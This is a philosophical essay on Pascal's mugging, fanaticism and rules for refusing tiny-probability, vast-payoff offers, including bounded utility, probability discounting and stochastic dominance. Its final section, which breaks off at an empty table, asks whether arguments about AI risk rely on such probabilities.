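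The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the system of witch-hunting was "too well designed" to have arisen without a hidden purpose, and argued that the rich used it to turn the anger of the poor against witches. Other scholars proposed that it benefited the clergy, city elites or men in general. Hofhuis and Boudry reply that the persecutors sincerely feared witches and that nobody seems to have gained much from the trials. They suggest that new elements entered the belief in witches by accident, and those that happened to produce more trials survived.

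An earlier paper, *Parasites of the Mind* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2018), sets limits on this kind of explanation. It rejects the view that all of human culture consists of selfish memes, and it doesn't count a belief as a parasite merely because it reduces people's biological fitness. It reserves the term for systems of false belief that cultural evolution has shaped in ways that work against the people who hold them.

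The evidence for all this is thin. Hofhuis and Boudry reinterpret the work of other historians, and they don't measure whether hunts lasted longer where people believed in sabbats. The philosopher Mary Midgley had used the same witch-hunts to argue that memes explain nothing, and that we need to understand what the persecutors thought and wanted. Most researchers on cultural evolution now avoid the concept of memes. Dawkins admitted that people usually alter ideas when they pass them on, and in a note to the 1989 edition he said he wasn't sure that human culture could support a Darwinian process. Boudry concedes in *Why mind viruses are real* that people tend to find such viruses among their opponents.

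Studies of living believers differ on whether belief in witchcraft benefits a community. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* (2025) reports two preregistered studies and finds that fear of witchcraft supports a social rule against making others envious, which suggests that the belief has some benefit for the community. A worldwide analysis, *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (2022), finds these beliefs especially widespread in countries with weak institutions, and associated with conformist cultures. Those results are correlations, and the same analysis suggests that any benefits come with anxiety, distrust and economic stagnation. In *The Agential View of Misfortune*, Planer and Sterelny (2024) review case studies of small societies in which people blame deaths and accidents on sorcery. They doubt that the benefits of this belief could outweigh its harms, but they don't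 find it easy to explain as a by-product of otherwise useful ways of thinking either.

These works deal with witchcraft rather than hell, and none of them tests whether a threat makes a belief spread faster. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same story with and without a threat of punishment and count how many pass it on. They could also vary the size of the threat, which matters most for Pascal's mugging. People who fear a curse may not fear it more when it would fall on 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

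If fear helps such claims spread, the number of people who repeat one is weaker evidence that it is true. Fear's role isn't evidence that the claim is false, since fear also helps true warnings spread, such as a warning that a well is poisoned. Dawkins's explanation, if it is right, shows why people might have believed in hell even if it didn't exist, but it doesn't settle whether it does.

### Why a maximiser would accept the cost

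An agent who maximises expected utility, and whose utility has no upper limit, could agree that handing over her savings encourages liars and say that she had already included this in her calculation. Suppose a lifetime of exploitation would cost her the equivalent of $10 million. A 10⁻⁹ chance of gaining $10¹⁸ has an expected value of $1 billion, so on average she still comes out well ahead. Because her loss from exploitation is finite, a large enough promised gain will outweigh it.

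Practical advice might still persuade her to save her money for a more credible claimant, or to spend it looking for better opportunities to gain something vast. But this would only change where her money went, and enormous, improbable payoffs would still sway her.

Most people would conclude that something is wrong with her rule. Rejecting a principle because it leads to an absurd conclusion is called a *reductio ad absurdum*. The argument has some force here, because hardly anyone would accept her way of life for themselves. But it is less decisive than the *money pump*, the standard argument against inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps she has what she started with and less money. She is certain to lose, and she can see this herself. The agent who pays muggers is only almost certain to lose, and she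 thinks each payment is worth the risk.

The reductio also doesn't identify the mistake. She might need to limit her utility, ignore very small probabilities, or lower her credences. Yudkowsky couldn't identify the mistake either in his 2007 post. He wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make", and whether he himself was wrong. He thought he might have the answer if he could state exactly what made him think he shouldn't pay.

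The psychiatrist Scott Alexander offers a defence for people who can't find the mistake in an argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, each of which seemed obviously right. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in ancient history and should trust the professors. If false arguments in a field convince you as often as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true, and you should keep the credence you had before. Alexander says he has never heard anyone coherently refute Pascal's mugging, but nobody he knows fully lives by it.

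This is good advice for someone who meets the stranger in the street, but it doesn't refute him. You would have to keep your earlier credence, however low it was, and also distrust the argument that you should multiply it by 3↑↑↑↑3. Alexander's approach allows this, since the multiplication is part of a clever argument with a disastrous conclusion. But he acknowledges that, while people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, they are also the only people who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

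### Vast promises as evidence about the claimant

The incentive to lie can also count as evidence against a claim. The philosopher Michael Huemer says that when a prince emails offering to share his fortune, the larger the sum, the less likely the story is to be true. He thinks this also explains what is wrong with Pascal's mugging.

If an email from a self-described prince offers you $30 million for a fee of $3,000, the fee is worth paying only if the chance that the offer is genuine exceeds 1 in 10,000. Almost all such emails are fraudulent, and a prince with $30 million is unlikely to need $3,000 from a stranger. Your credence should therefore be far below that threshold, and you can delete the email without giving up expected utility.

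The stranger with the magic powers can name a number that makes the threshold as low as he likes. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* showed how little near-certainty helps. Let *N* be the number of people he threatens. If your credence that he means it is only 1/√*N*, the expected number of deaths is

*N* × (1/√*N*) = √*N*

which is still unimaginably large when *N* is 3↑↑↑3. The incentive to lie is a reason to lower your credence, but not by enough to offset a number like that.

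The computer scientist Nick Szabo applied a related argument to whole movements in a 2012 blog post, *Pascal's Scams*. His term refers to belief systems that encourage people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. According to *Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012), an online discussion of the post, he confirmed that he meant people who expected a technological singularity, among others. By simple arithmetic, one chance in 1,000 of winning $1 billion justifies nearly $1 million of effort, while one chance in a billion is worth only $1. But Szabo says that such low probabilities usually come from poor evidence, not from a lottery with known odds, and that with poor evidence we can't tell which of the two chances we have.

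This is a good reason to distrust the figure of $1 million, but it doesn't make the expected value small. If you think the true chance is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion, the expected value is still about $500,000, because almost all of the average comes from the higher estimate.

Szabo also says that new evidence is as likely to raise a poorly supported probability by some factor as to lower it by the same factor. This can't be right for someone whose credences are consistent. If your credence is 1 in 1,000, and you think it is equally likely to rise to 1 in 100 or fall to 1 in 10,000, your credence should already be the average of those two, about 1 in 200. A credence of 1 in 1,000 is consistent only if the fall is ten times as likely as the rise.

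He adds in parentheses that a fall is more likely, because of human imagination and bias. That seems to me the better argument. People who promote a vast possibility tend to overestimate its probability, so we should start from a lower one. How much lower depends on the movement and its evidence, so we can't work it out from a general warning about Pascal's scams.

### Acts and policies

Governments that refuse to pay ransoms know that a hostage may die as a result, but they expect that paying would lead to more kidnappings. They are choosing a *policy*, a general rule for responding to a type of situation, instead of judging each case by itself. An agent who faces a mugger could reason the same way. Even if paying has the higher expected utility once he has made his threat, she might do better with a policy of refusing, because people would then have little reason to threaten her.

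To compare the policies, let *V* be the harm in a mugger's threat and *C* the total cost of paying everyone who makes one. Let *u* be your credence that someone with real powers will inflict this harm because you refuse to pay, even though he knew that you never do. Let *d* be your credence that someone with real powers will choose you as a target because you pay, and then inflict the harm anyway, perhaps because you have run out of money. Refusing is the better policy when

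*u* − *d* < *C* / *V*

Suppose a billion liars would each take $5 from you, so that *C* is $5 billion, and *V* is 10¹⁵ dollars. Refusing is better unless *u* exceeds *d* by at least five in a million, and it is hard to see why it would. But if *V* is 10³⁰ dollars, any difference above 5 × 10⁻²¹ makes paying the better policy. As with the Christian and anti-Christian gods, the answer depends on a difference too small for anyone to have evidence about. Thinking about policies gives a strong reason to ignore ordinary extortion, but an agent with unbounded utility still faces the problem, because she will compare policies using the same arithmetic she used for acts.

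Refusing can't prevent a threat that has already been made, but she may still have reason to keep to the policy. One possible reason is that her reputation affects future muggers. Another comes from *timeless decision theory* and applies even if nobody else will ever find out what she did. In this theory, an agent chooses as if her decision also determined what anyone who accurately predicts her will expect. A mugger who can predict a refusal has no reason to make the threat. *Extortion and Pascal's wager* applies this to God and concludes that you should respond to a god who offers you heaven but ignore one who threatens you with hell.

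According to the post, nobody has yet worked out how to distinguish trade from extortion, and treating the wager as a threat is a problem because heaven and hell might simply be facts about the universe. Even with a clear distinction, refusing only extortion would not stop muggers, because a false offer is as easy to make as a false threat. Bostrom's mugger makes an offer, and Yudkowsky's stranger could say that the people are already in danger and that he will save them for five dollars.

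A safer policy would be to ignore any claim of vast stakes that is as easy to make falsely as truthfully. This removes the first premise of the objection, because the policy rewards only claims that are hard to fake. It would still allow acting on some warnings, such as an astronomer's report that an asteroid is on course for Earth, because she can publish her measurements for others to check. Acting on her warning might encourage other astronomers to exaggerate, so their work is worth checking, but it won't increase the number of asteroids heading for Earth. An agent with unbounded utility would still have to explain why she ignores the tiny chance that one of the uncheckable claims is true.

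### A machine that makes itself immune

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers a machine with general intelligence whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a few resources. A credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat could be enough to make it comply. A person can't simply decide to stop caring about a threat, but the paper suggests that the machine might change its own goals so that giving in to such threats no longer maximised its utility.

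Miller and colleagues argue that a machine would give up its current goals only if it expected that doing so would serve them better. For that to happen, how others treat the machine must matter to those goals, and others must be able to see at least some of its goals. If potential muggers can read the machine's code and see that it will never pay, they will probably leave it alone. Otherwise, they have no reason to stop, and the machine gains nothing by changing its goals.

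The machine would also need a definition of the demands it would refuse. Miller and colleagues compare someone who won't agree to split $100 unless he gets at least $80, which looks close to blackmail, with a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. A definition that is too broad would stop the machine from trading with anyone, while a mugger could get around one that is too narrow by rewording his threat as an offer.

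Even with a perfect definition, a machine with unbounded utility might not make the change. It has to judge the change by its current goals, which give enormous weight to the chance that someone with real powers will carry out his threat regardless. It therefore faces the same comparison between *u* and *d* as a person choosing a policy. A mugger who heard of the plan could also threaten to destroy 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips if the machine altered its goals. The machine would still have its old goals when he made this threat, so it would have to take him seriously.

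## Rules that would refuse such offers, and what they cost

An agent who chooses her policies by expected utility may still pay the mugger. To be sure of refusing, she has to change the calculation by limiting the utilities, lowering the credences, or combining them in some way other than multiplying and adding. Philosophers and others have proposed rules of each kind, and every one has consequences that are hard to accept.

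### A ceiling on utility

*Bounded utility* is a scale of value with a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. Suppose the utility of *y* extra years of happy life is

*y* / (*y* + 100)

A hundred years is then worth 0.5, ten thousand years about 0.99, and no number of years is worth 1. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, so the promise is worth less than 10⁻¹⁶ however many days it contains. The happy day his money could buy is worth about 0.00003, so Pascal keeps his money.

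If the scale has a floor as well as a ceiling, expected utilities also converge, which removes the problem that de Blanc proved for unbounded utility. The rule is also fairly orthodox, since the standard axioms of expected utility theory typically require bounded utilities (Kosonen 2025, *Tiny probabilities of great value*). But Kosonen points out that a very high ceiling changes little. If Pascal's ceiling were 10²⁰ happy days, and his utility rose steadily up to that point, he would still hand over his wallet for a promise of 10¹⁸.

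A low ceiling also has odd results. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a choice between two tosses of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If ten billion years already brings you close enough to the ceiling, you should choose A, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years. This is a serious drawback for a rule that was supposed to deal with muggers, because the choice involves no tiny probabilities. A floor is even harder to defend, because once enough people are suffering, it implies that more victims hardly matter.

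Bounded utility also favours some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life was always this good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, total value is already near its upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Bounded utility could therefore favour helping a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

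Bounded utility creates a further problem for people who think an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. In her 2022 thesis, *Tiny probabilities of vast value*, Kosonen shows that they must sometimes choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose utility equals total welfare up to a ceiling of 100. Under plan A, a coin toss gives Ann and Bob 100 units each or leaves both with nothing. Under plan B, the toss decides which of them gets 99 while the other gets nothing. Each would prefer plan A, which offers an even chance of 100 instead of 99. But plan A has an expected utility of only 50, because welfare above the ceiling adds no utility, while plan B has 99.

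### Lower credences for larger claims

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different solution, which leaves utility unbounded. Suppose that *N* people exist and one person's choice decides what happens to all the others. Only one in *N* of them can be that person. Before you look at any evidence, your credence that you are the one should therefore be at most about 1/*N*. Whatever number the stranger names, the expected number of people you would save is no more than

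(1/*N*) × *N* = 1

Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. If a universe contains 3↑↑↑3 people, almost everyone in it who believes that they can save the rest is mistaken, which is a better reason for the penalty than wanting to refuse the offer.

*Pascal's Muggle* objects that no possible evidence could then persuade you of a large enough claim, and the problem extends beyond strangers with magic powers. In another example from the post, a physicist finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create 10^(10¹⁰⁰) people, so anything we do that affects humanity's survival affects that many lives. Her colleague has to reject the equations, however well they fit, because they would give people alive today too much influence.

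The penalty does no such harm at ordinary astronomical scales. A prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome, the amount you get from watching 226 fair coin tosses.

Yudkowsky also found a partial repair. Suppose the stranger opens a fiery portal in the sky, which is a billion times more likely to appear if he is honest than if he is lying. Your credence rises from 1/*N* to 10⁹/*N*, so paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. You pay, and you would pay just as readily if he had named a larger number, since only the strength of the evidence matters. But you still think he is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky found this "a bit suspicious", and said that if the sky opened he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. A perfectly consistent reasoner couldn't revise a prior this way, but he thought it acceptable for people, who can't work out everything their beliefs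 imply.

Even without any evidence for the stranger's story, the penalty leaves one expected life saved for five dollars, which is an excellent bargain. Asking the stranger to save a five-hundredth as many people for a penny would be an even better one. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with Solomonoff's prior. If the stranger's story takes 1,200 bits to state, the expected number of lives saved drops from one to about 10⁻³⁶¹. He said he could see no better candidate for a prior, but described the problem as wide open.

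In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related correction for estimates of how much good a donation does. An estimate is one piece of evidence, and you should combine it with what you already know about such projects. Suppose the benefits of most projects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates a benefit of *X*, and the estimate has a standard error of *s*, the benefit you should expect is

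*X* / (1 + *s*²)

| Estimate | Standard error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

In the last three rows, the error is as large as the estimate, as it might be for a claim with hardly any support. In these rows, larger claims are worth less, so a mugger who raises his offer makes it less attractive.

This is good advice about most charities, but it works against the mugger mostly because it assumes a bell curve, which gives a benefit of 40 units a probability of less than 10⁻³⁴⁹. Even if you carefully measured a benefit that large, you would have to conclude that you had made a mistake, because mistakes are much more common than that. The dark energy equations raised the same problem. A less strict prior might apply the bell curve to the benefit's order of magnitude, with a mean of 0 and a standard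 deviation of 1. An estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ that is uncertain by three orders of magnitude then shrinks only to about 10¹⁰. The mugger can make up for this by adding zeros, unless your uncertainty also grows with every zero he adds.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714. Nicholas Smith defended a version in 2014, and Bradley Monton, who defended the rule in 2019, named it *Nicolausian discounting*. If your threshold is one in a trillion, Pascal's credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion counts as zero, and no promise can make the mugger's offer worth taking.

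But you can divide any risk into parts that each fall below the threshold. Suppose a dam one kilometre long has a 1% chance of bursting next year. It could burst during any of about 31 million seconds, at any of a million millimetres along its length. Each combination of a second and a millimetre has a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so if you ignore every combination, you ignore the whole 1% risk. Dividing a risk among many acts has the same effect. If a trillion acts each have a one in two trillion chance of causing a disaster, and everyone ignores that chance, the probability of at least one disaster is about 39%.

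Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair they call *tail discounting*. You arrange the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only those at each end whose combined probability stays below the threshold. All the ways the dam could burst are now together at the bad end, and their combined probability is 1%, so they count.

Tail discounting still has strange results near the threshold. A chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of saving one life just above it. A mugger who could raise your credence slightly above the threshold could demand anything he liked. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise way of applying the rule either leads back to verdicts like those it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences, which make people vulnerable to the money pump.

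Kosonen discusses a version without a numerical threshold, in which you ignore whatever you know will not happen. You can dismiss the stranger if you know that he has no magic powers. Whether you can know this without being certain of it depends on what knowledge is. The rule may also have a slicing problem. If you know that your lottery ticket will lose, you presumably know the same about every other ticket, but one of them will win.

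### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) explores a rule that uses neither thresholds nor expected values. Under this rule, you may choose any option that no alternative *stochastically dominates*. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching each possible target and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three dominates an even chance of saving one or two.

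This rule looks much too weak. It would let you save one person for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving a million, because the certain option gives you a better chance of saving at least one. Tarsney found that the rule becomes much stronger if you are also uncertain about things your choice doesn't affect.

Suppose you care about the total number of good lives in the universe and have only a vague idea of what it is. You can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Choose any target for the total. Saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the universe falls exactly one life short. Saving 1,000 makes the difference if it falls short by anything from 1 to 1,000. If each of these shortfalls has about the same probability, *δ*, the two options raise the chance of reaching the target by

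Save one life: *δ*

Take the 1% chance: 0.01 × 1,000 × *δ* = 10*δ*

If the same is true for every target, the 1% chance dominates and you have to take it, as expected value would also require.

An option with 1 chance in 10 quadrillion of success raises your chance of reaching any target by at most 10⁻¹⁶, however many lives it would save. You may therefore refuse it and save one life for certain instead, if doing so raises your chance of reaching some target by more than 10⁻¹⁶. This line between ordinary gambles and muggings isn't arbitrary, which makes the rule more attractive than a threshold.

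The rule permits you either to refuse the mugger or to pay him. How far it restricts you depends on how uncertain you are about distant galaxies. With enough uncertainty, *δ* could be less than 10⁻¹⁶ for every target, and you might have to accept the long shot. People who care only about their own lives have much less of this uncertainty, so the rule gives them little guidance about which risks to take.

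### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas's paradox shows why a better rule is unlikely to avoid all these drawbacks. You are about to die when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers you a series of trades. In this version, each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces your chance of getting them by 1%.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
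|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in a billion |

After *n* trades your chance is 0.99ⁿ, and 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. Each trade looks like a good one, since you give up a hundredth of your chance for ten times as much life. If you accept them all, you will almost certainly die tonight. (In the original, each trade costs only 0.1%, and after 50,000 trades the chance is below 10⁻²¹.)

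Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three things:

1. *Recklessness*: the last ticket really is better than the first. This is essentially what other philosophers call *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any certain modest gain.
2. *Timidity*: at some point a trade is not worth making, although it costs only a sliver of probability and the prize could be as large as you like.
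3. *Intransitivity*: every ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

With the bounded scale used earlier, you would accept four trades, for a 96% chance of 10,000 years. You would refuse the fifth even if it offered a trillion trillion years. That may seem sensible for a single life, but it is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives. With unbounded utility and a threshold of one in a trillion, you would accept all 2,000 trades and 749 more, leaving you about one chance in a trillion of surviving the night. A threshold high enough to stop you while you still had a good chance of living would also make you ignore serious everyday risks.

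Hanson's and Karnofsky's rules don't help here, because the devil's odds are stipulated in the thought experiment. Someone who follows these rules and has unbounded utility is still a fanatic, but expects never to meet a mugger with good enough odds. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* recommends roughly this position as the most promising way to justify not paying the mugger, while accepting that some long shots would still be worth taking.

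Beckstead and Thomas give another argument against timidity. Suppose a draw has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. You can change it so that it saves 10,000, except in one winning case out of a hundred, when it saves 999. The next change makes these numbers 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 changes, the draw has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and in the other 0.1% of cases that used to win, it saves nobody. Each change seems a clear improvement. But a timid theory can imply that the final draw is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

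### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is correct. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, a forum post about his research, Hayden Wilkinson said he knew of no philosopher who had explicitly defended the view in print. His paper *In defence of fanaticism* defends it by arguing that the alternatives are worse, partly because they make our decisions depend on remote events that we can't affect.

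In Kosonen's simple version of this argument, a safe option creates one good life, while a risky option has a 19% chance of creating ten and otherwise creates none. Whichever you choose, a distant planet will have between zero and nine good lives. The table has a column for each of these ten possibilities.

| Probability | 19% | 9% | 9% | … | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
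| Risky option | 10 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |
| Total if you play safe | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 10 |
| Total if you take the risk | 10 | 1 | 2 | … | 9 |

Each of the last two rows contains every number from 1 to 10. The number with a 19% chance is 1 if you play safe and 10 if you take the risk, so the risky option stochastically dominates. If the planet shouldn't affect your choice, the risky option must also be better without it. Taking a 19% chance of ten lives isn't fanatical, but the same method works for a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than a million lives, and for any smaller chance with a large enough prize. To avoid fanaticism, you have to reject stochastic dominance or let the planet affect your choice.

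Wilkinson has a further objection if you let what is happening on another planet influence your choice. You might choose the risky option because you don't know what is happening there, while knowing that you would choose the safe one if you found out, whatever the answer was.

These arguments are strong, but Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed in a 2024 paper that their premises conflict in other cases. His main example, as Kosonen explains it, uses the *St Petersburg game*. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes *n* tosses, 2ⁿ good lives come into existence. Suppose Earth and the distant planet both play, using the same tosses. The total is 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives.

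Now suppose both places play a worse game, in which every prize is one life smaller. A second coin decides which of them gets only one life, while the other gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Each place then has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on, as the worse game requires. But the total is always 2ⁿ⁺¹, the same as when both places play the better game. If distant events never matter, two better games must be better than two worse ones, even though the totals here are equal. So stochastic dominance is inconsistent with the principle that distant events never matter.

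A defender of fanaticism can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to places whose fortunes are independent of each other. Wilkinson has explored the second option. Both restrictions avoid the contradiction and still lead to fanaticism, but each needs some justification besides avoiding the contradiction.

Fanatics can also be certain to lose money. A fanatic prefers the St Petersburg game to any finite number of lives, even though every possible result is finite. Suppose she holds a ticket for an improved game that always gives one extra life. Whatever result she gets, once she learns it she will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange. She has paid to keep a ticket that she could have kept for nothing. This is a stronger objection than the one about muggers, because the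 agent who paid them was only almost certain to end up worse off, but it depends on a game with infinitely many possible prizes.

Recent work has mostly moved away from both extremes. Kosonen judged in 2025 that the debate was still inconclusive. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies to Wilkinson that some arguments for fanaticism affect only the less plausible moderate theories, and that the others raise problems that fanatics share. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that it can be rational to hold a range of attitudes to extreme risks, and that only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite are ruled out. On this view, a person can accept some long shots or refuse them without being irrational. This fits the unsettled state of the arguments, but it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to accept such an offer.

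Being unsure which theory is right may still lead to fanaticism. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory with bounded utility and 1% confident in one with unbounded utility. If you treat this like any other uncertainty and average the two theories' utilities, the average is also unbounded, and you will act as a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas think this could be a reason not to treat doubts about values like other uncertainty.

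### Which rules also answer Pascal's wager

A fanatic about finite payoffs also has to accept the logic of the original wager. For any certain finite gain, there is some finite number of happy years large enough that she prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. Eternal happiness is better than that number of years, so she must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal happiness to the certain gain.

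Hanson's penalty works only against the mugger. It rests on the improbability that you are the one person on whom everyone else depends, but everyone faces Pascal's choice, and each person decides only about her own salvation. Yudkowsky also limits the penalty to worlds with finitely many events. Karnofsky's adjustment doesn't work against the wager either, because dividing an infinite estimate by any finite number leaves it infinite. You could choose a prior that allows only finite benefits, but that would assume from the start that there is no heaven of the kind Pascal describes.

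Ignoring small probabilities lets people reject the wager if their credence in God is below their threshold. Few unbelievers are likely to have a credence below one in a trillion, and the rule gives someone whose credence is 1% no reason to reject the wager.

Stochastic dominance can deal with infinite payoffs because it never adds utilities. Suppose a woman is sure of 50 happy years without religion and would have the equivalent of 45 with it, not counting any afterlife. She may decline the wager, since belief would lower her chance of getting at least 50. But the rule would let her decline even if she were 99% sure that God exists. If she cared about the whole universe and was very uncertain how much good it contained, the rule could require her to believe at a much smaller credence.

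Bounded utility removes the infinite reward, so the size of her credence matters again. On the scale *y* / (*y* + 100), 50 years are worth 0.333, 45 years 0.310, and heaven at most 1. If we leave out hell and rival gods, she should decline when her credence in God is below 1/30. If the ceiling were a million times higher, and utility were proportional to years up to that ceiling, she should wager even at a credence well below one in a million. She would then need the anti-Christian god to justify declining.

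## Whether the case for concern about AI relies on tiny probabilities

The rules for refusing Pascal's mugger mostly concern probabilities like one in a trillion. Someone who treats anything that small as zero still has to take seriously a 10% chance of dying. Critics who compare AI risk to Pascal's wager usually assume that the probability is tiny, and people who work on the risk usually reply that it isn't, but often the two sides are talking about different probabilities.

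### The charge

In 2012 Szabo counted people who expected a technological singularity among the victims of his Pascal's scams. In 2015 Dylan Evans, in *The Great AI Swindle*, compared worry about AI to Pascal's mugging. He accepted that machines far more capable than people might be dangerous, but thought other dangers this century were more probable. According to Evans, people who worry about AI argue that even a very low probability of extinction justifies some effort, because so much is at stake. The same reasoning leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the mugging story. "It is easy to make the sums come out right," Evans wrote, especially if you invent billions of future people who live for billions of years. Separately, he questioned the motives of people who warn about AI.

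When someone reposted the essay on a forum, readers noticed that Evans never explained why an AI disaster was improbable. One thought his whole case depended on confusing "improbable" with "the kind of absurd improbability involved in Pascal's wager". Another suggested insurance as a better comparison. Most houses never burn down, but people still consider it reasonable to buy fire insurance.

By 2026 the comparison was familiar enough to be a joke. The technology site Techdirt attributes each article to an invented department, and in September it attributed Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) to the "Pascal's-AI-wager" department. Moody dislikes the word "rogue", but he describes several break-ins by AI agents in detail and takes researchers' alarm about them seriously. The label comes with no argument for the comparison.

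### Large payoffs and small probabilities

Yudkowsky had answered a version of the charge before Evans made it, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He had remarked over lunch that losing an infinite future would outweigh every finite mistake a person could make, and someone asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. People said the same about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky thought they were reasoning like this:

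1. The payoff is very large.
2. The argument would therefore work even if the probability were tiny.
3. Therefore the probability is tiny.
4. There is no need to think about it any further.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Someone playing Russian roulette has a great deal at stake, and the probability of losing is one in six. Yudkowsky said that the wager's flaws were its tiny probability and the possibility of other gods, just as improbable, who offer the opposite payoff for the same act. He did not consider the large payoff a flaw.

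Many unbelievers don't think God's existence is extremely improbable. For someone who puts it at 1%, the problem with the wager is that there could be rival gods. So even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is substantial, the argument for concern about AI avoids only one of the two faults Yudkowsky finds in the wager. It would still have the other if efforts to reduce the danger were just as likely to increase it.

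Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is "nonzero". He adds a footnote because readers tend to take "nonzero" to mean "very small". He says he is not making a Pascal's wager argument, and puts the probability over the next hundred years near 10%.

*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), starts from a rule of safety engineering: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before you can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that launching would be too dangerous.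 NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

NASA's management said it had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 shuttle launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard for AI. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He regards this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone.

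An obvious weakness of Price's rule is that a mugger can always threaten a bigger catastrophe. Price grants that the point is reasonable, and says that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgement. He doesn't think it matters for AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The rule also covers only which risks deserve attention, not how much to spend on them or what to spend it on.

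### Three different probabilities

Suppose someone proposes a project to reduce the risk from AI. Let *p* be the probability that AI will kill everyone if the project doesn't go ahead, and let *r* be the fraction of that risk that the project would remove. There are *N* people alive, about 8.2 billion. If AI doesn't kill them, there is some probability *s* that humanity will go on to have an astronomically large number of descendants, *F*. Leaving smaller futures aside, the expected number of lives saved is

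*p* × *r* × (*N* + *s* × *F*)

A critic who calls this a Pascal's wager could mean that *p*, *r* or *s* is tiny. The table uses invented numbers to show how much it matters which one is tiny.

| | *p* | *r* | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | With 10³⁰ future lives and *s* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
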